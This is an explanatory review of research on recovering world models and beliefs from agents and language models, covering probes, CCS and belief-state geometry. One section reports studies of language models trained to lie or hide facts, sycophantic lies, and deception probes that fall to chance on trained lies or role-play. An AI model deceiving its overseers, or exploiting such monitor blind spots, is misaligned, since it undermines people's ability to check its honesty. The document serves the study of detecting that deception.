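Inferring transition probabilities from an agent's choices requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals without its choices revealing anything about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

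### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, ten agents for each amount, and compared the extracted probabilities with the true ones.

| Steps of experience | Average error at depth 10 | Average error at depth 100 | Average error at depth 600 |
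|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The extraction worked fairly well anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice.

However, all these agents were planners. Each built an explicit model from its experience and used it to calculate its choices. Deeper questions hardly helped with the least experienced agents, probably because the procedure was already recovering their models accurately and the models themselves were wrong. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an agent's world model from its choices. It does not test the more surprising part of the claim, that a network trained without an explicit model would also contain a world model. The evidence for that part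 is the proof, which depends on its assumptions.

### Relaxing the assumptions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these assumptions. The first is that the agent never acts at random. The observer now looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to choose green than red, and the error bound grows. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.11 with 50 attempts and 0.03 with 500. The failure rate δ must also be below 0.5. An agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would always have a 50% chance of success. That is at least half of the best possible chance, so the agent would meet the standard for δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the world.

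The second is that the agent sees the current state. Cifuentes proves that the result still holds when the agent sees only partial observations, or even when every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so after pressing a button the agent can move at random until it happens to have made all its attempts. It may reach the goal without noticing. It needs to know the transition probability to choose the right button, but it doesn't need to know which state it is in. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead of true states, and might also fail if slow success counted for less.

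Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough. With ten attempts, the two options in the original procedure cover all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. The simpler questions compare just two sequences, such as three successes in a row and a single failure. If P = 0.7, three successes have a probability of 0.34 and one failure 0.30, so the agent should choose the three successes. Four successes have a probability of only 0.24, so the agent should choose the single failure over them. These two choices are enough to show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

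The requirement of competence is harder to relax. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed failure rate δ below 1 can hold for goals of every depth n if the agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions without randomness, from the current state and goal alone. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that achieves 95% of the best possible chance at one step can fall to about 8% on a goal that repeats the step 50 times. The error bound of Richens and colleagues approaches zero only if δ stays the same as n grows, and for most real agents it won't.

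Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time and accept the extracted value only if the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability. In a 625-cell maze, the agent found near-optimal routes when they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, but often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The test requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so a tester can use it to confirm that an agent knows something, but not to learn something new from the agent. Lu and colleagues also show that when an agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false world model that makes its behaviour look competent, so the observer can't tell whether the agent had false beliefs or planned badly.

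Real systems also violate the simpler assumptions that an agent can return to earlier states and that its environment stays the same. A coding agent cannot undo deleting the only copy of a file, and the websites that a shopping agent uses change from week to week.

### How the world works and what the agent thinks now

Even if all the assumptions held, the extracted probabilities would describe the effects of actions, not the agent's belief state. In the tiger game, they would show that listening leaves the tiger where it is and that opening a door places it at random. Two agents can both know this while one assigns a probability of 0.97 to the tiger being on the left and the other assigns 0.50. An observer could not calculate the belief from the extracted probabilities and a record of the sounds, because the calculation also needs the observation function (here, that listening is 85% accurate),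 which Cifuentes's theorem does not recover. To measure the current belief from choices, the observer would have to offer bets on where the tiger is now, as Ramsey proposed, and the agent would have to treat the bets like any other decision.

The theorem also doesn't establish where the network stores its world model or whether it uses that model to plan. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because its policy is computed from them. But the observer infers each probability by combining many separate answers. A lookup table could give the robot's answers by listing "red" for every k up to 6 and "green" from 7 onwards. An observer could infer from these entries that the probability of picking up the block is between about 0.65 and 0.74, though no entry contains the number 0.7. A network could spread its knowledge over its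 responses in the same way, without any single activation representing the probability. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look inside the network, as they have done with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

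## How is a belief decoded from activations, and when does it count as one?

The usual way to look for a belief inside a network is to train a probe on its activations. Training a probe is easy, but it is hard to show that the probe has found something the network believes, rather than something the probe computed itself or something that merely correlates with the truth.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that plays the tiger game carries a belief about where the tiger is. The work has four steps:

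1. Choose a quantity to predict, such as which door the tiger is behind.
2. Run the network through thousands of games. At each moment, save the activation h from one layer, with a label giving the tiger's actual position.
3. Fit the probe ŷ = softmax(Wh + c) to most of this data.
4. Test the probe on the remaining games.

In the formula, W has one row of weights for each possible answer, and c has one constant for each. Multiplying a row by h and adding the constant gives that answer a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts W and c to give the correct labels high probabilities, and leaves the network unchanged.

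Suppose the network tracks the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds, d, and the number of steps remaining, t, but stores them as d + t and d − t. After two sounds from the left with one step remaining, the activation vector h is (3, 1). A trained probe might have weights of (0.867, 0.867) for "left", (0, 0) for "right", and constants of zero. Its scores are then 3.47 and 0, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, the correct belief. The weights for "left" form a direction in activation space. Changing t moves h at right angles to that direction, so it doesn't affect the answer. Training the probe undoes the mixing, so the network's freedom to choose its coordinates is not a serious obstacle to probing.

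With a language model, the researcher must also choose a layer and a text position. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a separate probe at every layer to tell true statements from false ones. They used the residual stream at the final token, because only that position can draw on the whole sentence. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes for simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. Probes for arithmetic succeeded only in much later layers.

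### How a probe can mislead

A probe may do the calculation itself. Suppose the activations hold only the separate sounds, with +1 for left and −1 for right. A linear probe can multiply each by about 1.73, add them up and output the correct belief, even though the network never combined them. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input. In the tiger game that probe would do just as well, so success on the activations would not show that the network keeps a belief.

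Truth probes have done better on this check. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a single direction in a language model's activations separated true from false statements, even on new subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with classifiers given only the wording. After training on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the wording classifier scored 0.49 on translations from Spanish, no better than chance, while the published probes scored 0.97.

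John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced another check, called the control task, in 2019. The researcher gives each distinct input a random label and retrains the probe. The network can't have learned random labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising them. If we label the 1,024 possible sequences of ten sounds at random, a linear probe on the sounds will do little better than chance, while a large neural probe could memorise the whole list. High accuracy from the large probe is therefore weaker evidence about the network.

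Even a simple probe can add knowledge that the network lacks. Suppose the agent assumes that listening is 70% accurate when it is actually 85% accurate. After two sounds from the left, the agent gives a probability of 0.84 that the tiger is there, so with one step remaining it listens again. A probe trained on the tiger's actual position would give 0.97 after the same two sounds, and a researcher who trusted it would expect the agent to open the door. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong, so that the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle but aren't what he believes.

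A probe may also track something that correlates with truth in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann's example is an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by detecting grass or sand. Random labels can't expose this problem, because the grass really is in the picture. The researcher needs test cases where the correlation fails. A cow on sand is one, and number comparisons are another. The wording classifier trained only on "x is larger than y" scored 0.00 on "x is smaller than y", presumably because it had learned that true sentences put the larger number first. The probe on Marks and Tegmark's smaller model scored 0.07, and the one on their larger model only 0.55.

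Finally, a probe may work only on material like its training data. Transfer tests check for this by changing one thing at a time. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applies them to medical questions. Changing the style of the language left the truth direction largely intact, but switching to a different collection of exam questions broke it. Testing a probe on new examples from the same source can therefore make it look much more general than it is.

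### The search for a truth direction

A language model could have beliefs about anything a sentence can express, so researchers can't train a separate probe for each belief. Instead, they look for a marker of truth that works for any claim that can be true or false.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes on 6,084 labelled statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and at first also got good results, with accuracy between 69% and 97% depending on the subject and layer, and about 82% on scientific facts.

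Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so the word had some effect on these probes' outputs, but they still did worse than random guessing. They next trained new probes on all the original statements, including the un-negated facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

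Poulis and colleagues found a similar failure in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, it worked on both kinds. The early layers seem to represent how a sentence's words fit together before the model has computed whether the whole sentence is true. Testing only positive statements would have missed the failure, because scores on those were nearly perfect at both depths.

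Supervised probes have another limitation, because they need labels. People can label only statements whose truth they already know, but a belief detector would be most useful for the rest. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had proposed a way round this, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It uses pairs of opposite statements, x⁺ and x⁻, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The method first subtracts the average activation of each group, to remove the difference between the words "yes" and "no". It then trains a probe p to minimise the average over all pairs of

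[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposites. The second prevents the probe from minimizing the first by always outputting 0.5.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
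| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The CCS formula uses no labels. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was correct on 71.2% of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also gave one model, UnifiedQA, a series of wrong answers before each question. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. This suggested that the activations still encoded the right answer when the output was wrong.

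As the last two rows of the table show, the loss is always lower for more extreme answers, so even if a model's degree of belief were 0.85, training would push the probe towards 0.99. At best, CCS can find what a model believes, but not how strongly the model believes it.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a worse problem when they applied CCS to simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30B. The loss was very low, but accuracy was only 50–57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because whichever end of the scale fits the labels better is counted as "true". In two of the three layers they tested, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average of at least 0.97 and sentences with "not" at most 0.04. The probe was detecting negation, which meets the method's consistency requirement but has nothing to do with truth. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out,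 CCS assumes that once the most prominent difference between the two groups is removed, the next most prominent must be knowledge, but often it isn't.

### Four standards for a belief

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that researchers needed a clearer idea of what they were looking for. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree, and meeting only one is not enough to count as a belief.

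| Standard | What it requires | A case that meets it but is not a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | A marker for "true and easy to check online", tested only on well-known facts |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded | A marker for what most Westerners believe, if those opinions are consistent |
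| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works on every subject | A marker for whether a sentence contains "not" |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output | A marker for whether a noun is plural, which the model uses to choose between "is" and "are" |

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well. But researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". On settled questions, a probe that tracks scientific consensus would score as well as one that tracks truth.

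Coherence covers more than negation. If a model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should be consistent about combinations too, such as two facts joined by "and". We can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, we know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even without knowing which.

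Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could decode them on a new subject, where decoding would be most useful. Better tools could change this by finding a pattern in directions that had looked unrelated.

The standard of use connects a belief to an action and is the hardest to test. A researcher can change the representation and check whether the output changes as it should. If a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day, turning its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false should make it recommend something else. But the right change depends on the model's goal, because true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one but lead them to say different things.

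### How well do truth and deception probes work now?

Most recent work tests probes on lies, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A probe that reliably detects lies would have to track belief and not just the content of the output.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists, even though training on one kind doesn't find it. Steering along that direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions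 specific to one subject improved them. The general direction therefore does well on accuracy and uniformity but may fail on use.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They tested probes for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. A standard probe averaged 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each set afterwards raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained on the set itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations clearly differ between honest and deceptive answers, but the differences vary with the kind of deception, and developers can't train a monitor on a kind that nobody has seen.

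These tests all rely on the assumption that the model believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked that assumption on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One kind of model treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. This is evidence that the model used its hidden belief, because the belief affected a task that didn't mention gender.

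Two kinds of activation probe detected lies fairly well when a prompt had requested the lies. One was trained on statements that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other read the model's activations while it answered the question "did you lie?" On lies the model had been trained to tell, the first probe fell almost to chance and the second did only somewhat better. Another AI model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, but this score overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

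Cooney and colleagues also corrected a prominent earlier result. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. The code that set the threshold contained a mistake, and the corrected figure was 73.2%.

A model told to role-play a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its normal assistant persona. They tested existing probes on 15 role-play characters. Most probes did well when true answers came from the assistant and false ones from the character, but a probe could pass that test by detecting which prompt was used. When both answers followed the same character prompt, several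 probes fell below chance.

One reason was that the probes had learned a mixture of truthfulness and obedience, because a truthful answer in ordinary training data usually also follows the instructions. In a separate test, the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probes scored two answers: "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right ones. All but one of the existing probes tended to rate "[11]" as more truthful, and the exception was a probe whose scores were reversed on other tests.

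Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that following instructions did not always mean answering truthfully. The table compares this probe with the earlier ones.

| Probe | Measure | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one kind of truth | AUROC | above 0.95 on the same kind | about 0.55 on sycophantic lies |
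| Honest or deceptive instructions | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 on prompted lies | 0.52 on trained lies |
| "Did you lie?" | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 on prompted lies | 0.65 on trained lies |
| Honest or deceptive instructions | AUROC | 0.86 with different prompts | 0.44 with the same character prompt |
| Truth separated from obedience | AUROC | 0.98 with different prompts | 0.98 with the same character prompt |

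The new probe shows that better training data can remove a known confusion, but it doesn't remove unknown ones. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe passed all the researchers' tests for confusions almost perfectly, yet scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so something the tests didn't cover must have caused the low score. Von Klinski and colleagues also haven't tested the new probe on models trained to lie, where both activation probes in the study by Cooney and colleagues lost much of their accuracy.

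Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A truth probe could therefore rate every sentence correctly and still miss the deception. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to the assumption that every statement must be classed as true or false, and their probe has more than two categories.

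### Do language models believe anything?

All these tests assume that a model has beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argued against saying that it does. A bare language model only predicts which words are likely to follow others, and it has no means of checking them against the world. On this view, it has no notion of truth or falsehood, and it may contain knowledge without believing it, as an encyclopedia does.

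Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but keeping track of the truth helped them reproduce. Training a model to predict text could favor truth-tracking in the same way, since a model that represents where Paris is can predict many different sentences about it. This doesn't prove that any model has beliefs. That question needs experiments, which so far have given mixed results by Levinstein and Herrmann's standards.

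In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies that language models are "just" next-word predictors, and separates the bare model from the products built on it. Talk of the bare model's beliefs is misleading because the model is passive, but a chatbot does things, which brings it a little closer to the kind of thing that can have beliefs.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) instead counts a state as a belief only if being false makes it defective. Falsely imagining that you are a chef, for example, is not defective, so it is not a belief. On this view, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because a false representation that improves its predictions is not defective. But if developers then train the model to be truthful, truth becomes part of what its internal states are for, and they can become beliefs.

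This account makes belief depend partly on a model's history. Two networks with identical activations could differ in whether they have beliefs, and no probe could detect the difference. That may be acceptable as a definition of belief, but it doesn't help predict what either network will do. What the later training actually rewarded also matters. Human raters often reward answers they like, so the model may learn to represent what pleases people rather than form a belief about the world.

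Another tradition, interpretationism, holds that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to models predicts their behaviour this well. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions about the same unknown fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers in each case with a single number, the model's inferred degree of belief. They required that a higher number always make the corresponding choice more likely.

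This worked well for the most capable models. A number inferred from either the stated probabilities or the decisions could predict the other, putting pairs of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent, and tended to require more certainty when the same choice was framed as a bet. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that bets could reveal a model's beliefs, since nobody can pay a model. The newer results suggest that capable models treat hypothetical stakes consistently enough for the method to work.

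It can also be unclear who has the belief. When Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about the same case several times, its probabilities varied, and about half of the variation within a case came from differences in its line of reasoning. A belief may therefore belong to one run of a model and not to the model in general. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly had to choose between the beliefs of the assistant and those of the character.

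In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the broader aim of propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system through its attitudes to propositions. These attitudes include believing that it is raining, wanting it to stop, and being 70% confident that it will. The central challenge is "thought logging", his term for building a system that records all the relevant attitudes as they change. Such a log is easy to write for the tiger agent because its belief and rewards are already labelled. For a language model, today's probes could supply only parts of the log. Each probe covers only propositions that a researcher has thought to test, and a direction that separates true from false sentences doesn't show whether the model believes a proposition, is supposing it for the sake of argument, or is attributing it to a character.

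Researchers usually have no correct degree of belief to compare a truth probe's output with, because nobody can calculate exactly how confident a model should be about the location of a company's headquarters after reading much of the internet. In a small artificial world, however, Bayes' theorem gives the correct probability distribution after every observation, so researchers can compare a network's activations with the whole distribution.

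## Do networks learn belief states that nobody built in?

Researchers make this comparison by training a network in an artificial world without giving it the rules, then checking whether its activations contain the correct belief. This work began with small recurrent agents and has since moved to language models, where the correct belief is harder to determine.

### Agents trained on reward

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) used a T-shaped maze. The agent's first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down, but it must walk along a corridor of length 50 before it can turn. They trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate the value of each action from the history, without using beliefs in the training.

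They compared each network's internal state with the correct belief using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. An internal state that revealed only the treasure's direction would score 1 bit. The maze has 102 world states in which the game is still running, and an optimal agent visits them equally often, so the highest possible score is log₂ 102, or about 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network below 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Mutual information and reward had a correlation of 0.82 across networks and stages of training.

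In this maze the correct belief is always certain, because the agent can work out its position from its own moves. The maze therefore tests memory more than the weighing of evidence. When 30% of moves went in a random direction, the agent could no longer be certain, and the correlation fell to 0.55. The correlation was 0.59 in a task where the agent climbs a mountain guided only by noisy altitude readings.

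Mutual information doesn't distinguish a belief from the evidence for it. A network that memorised its whole history would get the maximum score, because the history determines the belief. But Lambrechts and his co-authors also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, information about the relevant belief rose and information about the irrelevant one fell, which wouldn't happen if the networks stored everything. The filtering was incomplete, though. With four irrelevant variables, the internal state still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

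Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether a linear map could recover the belief from a network's internal state. In their task, taken from experiments on mice, an odour signals that a reward will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but on 10% of trials no reward comes. The longer the wait, the more the belief should shift from "the reward is on its way" to "there is no reward this time". The researchers trained recurrent networks with 50 units to predict future reward, then fitted a linear map from the internal state to the correct belief over 25 world states.

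On new trials, the map explained 67% of the variance in the beliefs, compared with 41% for the same networks before training. An untrained network carries traces of recent inputs, which a fitted map can turn into a rough belief, so only the increase from 41% to 67% is evidence of learning.

Networks with just two units also learned to predict reward accurately, but a linear map recovered much less of the belief from them. Kuo and colleagues similarly found that a network can play an easy version of the tiger game almost optimally without matching the belief state.

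The trained networks differed most clearly from the untrained ones in how their internal states changed over time. An odour affects the correct belief for up to 14 time steps, until the last moment a reward could arrive. A reward affects it for only 10, the shortest gap before the next odour. Every trained network kept a trace of the odour for longer than a trace of the reward, and the untrained networks did not.

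### Beliefs about what comes next

Language models start by learning to predict text, which gives them a different reason to keep track of the world. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with small transformers and hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is like a POMDP without actions or rewards: a hidden world state changes at random and produces a token at each step. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ᵢⱼ be the probability that the process, when in state i, produces token x and moves to state j. If the row of numbers η is the current belief, then after token x the new belief is

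η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the tiger agent's update with the action left out.

One of their examples endlessly repeats the pattern "0, 1, random digit". It has three states, depending on which part of the pattern comes next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has these beliefs:

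| Digits seen | "0" is next | "1" is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. After "0, 1", the second digit to come is certain to be 0, while after "1, 0" it is 1 with probability 3/4. A recurrent network has to keep such beliefs distinct to predict later digits well. It's less obvious that a transformer must, because it can look back at the earlier digits at every step.

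We can draw a belief over three states as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. With four states, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron. For any number of states, the shape is called a probability simplex.

The beliefs an observer can reach often form a fractal inside the simplex. Suppose a process has states A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.8 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.1 each. It then produces a token that names its new state with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an observer who was certain of state A sees token A, their belief becomes (0.97, 0.015, 0.015). If they were certain of B, it becomes (0.47, 0.47, 0.06), and if they were certain of C, it becomes (0.47, 0.06, 0.47). Every other belief lands between these three points,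 so token A shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller one near corner A. Tokens B and C do the same near their own corners, leaving a gap in the middle. A second token shrinks this whole pattern again, which gives nine smaller triangles, and after ten tokens there are 59,049. The pattern repeats at every scale because the observer applies the same three updates repeatedly.

Shai and his co-authors trained a transformer to predict the next token of a similar three-state process. For every possible input, they recorded the 64 numbers in the final layer's residual stream and calculated the correct belief. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities, and its output reproduced the predicted fractal. They ran three checks:

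- The fractal appeared gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture alone.
- A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%.
- When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its link to the text, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

The picture is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a weighted sum of the past tokens, with each token counting half as much as the one after it, also produces a fractal triangle. A harder test uses a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who has to work out where the pattern starts can hold 36 different beliefs, which no weighted sum of the tokens can reproduce.

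No single layer of the transformer contained these beliefs, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered them. Shai and colleagues then compared the distances between the network's representations with the distances between the corresponding correct beliefs, which accounted for 95% of the variation. Distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The transformer had therefore learned distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token.

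These processes had only three to five states and two or three tokens. The experiments didn't test whether the transformer updates one belief to get the next, or whether it uses the beliefs at all. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee that a linear map will work, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### Many beliefs at once

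A single belief covering every hidden variable quickly becomes too large to store as the number of variables grows. Suppose an agent is unsure where the tiger is and whether it is raining. There are four combinations, so a joint belief needs three numbers. If the two questions are unrelated, two probabilities are enough. With five hidden variables of three states each, there are 243 combinations, so a joint belief needs 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs need only 10.

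In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns separate beliefs about several hidden processes or one joint belief about all of them. They ran five processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so the tokens themselves didn't show that there were five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. Separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions to reach that figure, and a joint belief would need 135. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint belief, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

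The researchers located each belief by varying one process while holding the other four fixed. The five beliefs lay in subspaces almost at right angles to one another, so someone could read or change one belief with little effect on the others. Within each subspace, though, directions overlap, and the overlap is part of how the belief is represented, as in the 120° layout for a three-state belief. A tool designed to find a separate direction for every feature would misrepresent these beliefs.

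Separate beliefs aren't always accurate. In another experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the token with a random one. An unlikely token is then probably noise, and the observer should trust it less as evidence about all five processes. The five beliefs are no longer independent, so storing them separately loses information. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, at every level of noise. They used more dimensions and predicted better only later, and mainly when there was a lot of noise. Finding separate beliefs in a network therefore doesn't show that they are correct.

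Shai and colleagues found partly similar results in recurrent networks, although the larger ones spread the information over more dimensions.

### Curved beliefs in Llama

All of these networks had learned one artificial world from scratch. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, instead used an ordinary language model, Llama-3.2-1B, without further training. They showed it a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

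They repeated this with nine means between 300 and 700. The activations formed a smooth curve, with similar means next to each other. Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold. A linear probe identified the correct mean with 0.87 accuracy in the first layer and 0.99 in the last, where guessing would score 0.11. The first-layer result isn't strong evidence of a belief, because one attention block can average the earlier numbers. The probes also worked only locally. One that separated 300 from 350 did worse and worse on higher means, so no single direction represented "a higher mean" along the whole curve.

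This makes steering harder. To move the model from a mean of 300 to 500, the standard method adds half the difference between the average activations for 700 and for 300, which moves the activations in a straight line off the curve. The output reached a mean of 500, but its spread became far too wide. When Sarfati and his co-authors moved the activations along the curve instead, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

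An even mixture of the two original distributions shows why the spread matters. Its mean is also 500, but its standard deviation is 224, and its numbers cluster near 300 and 700 rather than near 500. A researcher who steered in a straight line to change only the model's belief about the mean would also change its uncertainty. The resulting behaviour would be a poor guide to how the original belief affected the model.

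Sarfati and his co-authors also changed the distribution after 1,000 numbers in a list, from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's mean moved quickly to 700. Its spread first widened, then returned to normal after about 300 tokens. An ideal Bayesian observer that assumed the distribution never changes would react much more slowly. After 300 numbers from the new distribution, its mean would be only about 392 and its standard deviation about 196.

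This is consistent with rational updating, because an observer who expects occasional changes should react faster. When the distribution switched back and forth repeatedly, the model adapted more quickly to later switches. But the result shows why beliefs are hard to check in a pretrained model. In the artificial worlds, the researchers knew the correct belief because they had trained the network on one fixed process. Here, the correct belief depends on the model's assumptions about how lists of numbers behave, which nobody knows.

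*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports similar curves in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each correct answer. The averages for the seven weekdays formed a loop. The model's output probabilities also formed a loop, because it gave most of its remaining probability to neighbouring days. The researchers then checked whether answers far apart in the activations were also far apart in the outputs. The table gives the correlations.

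| Answers | Distance measured along the curve | Distance measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
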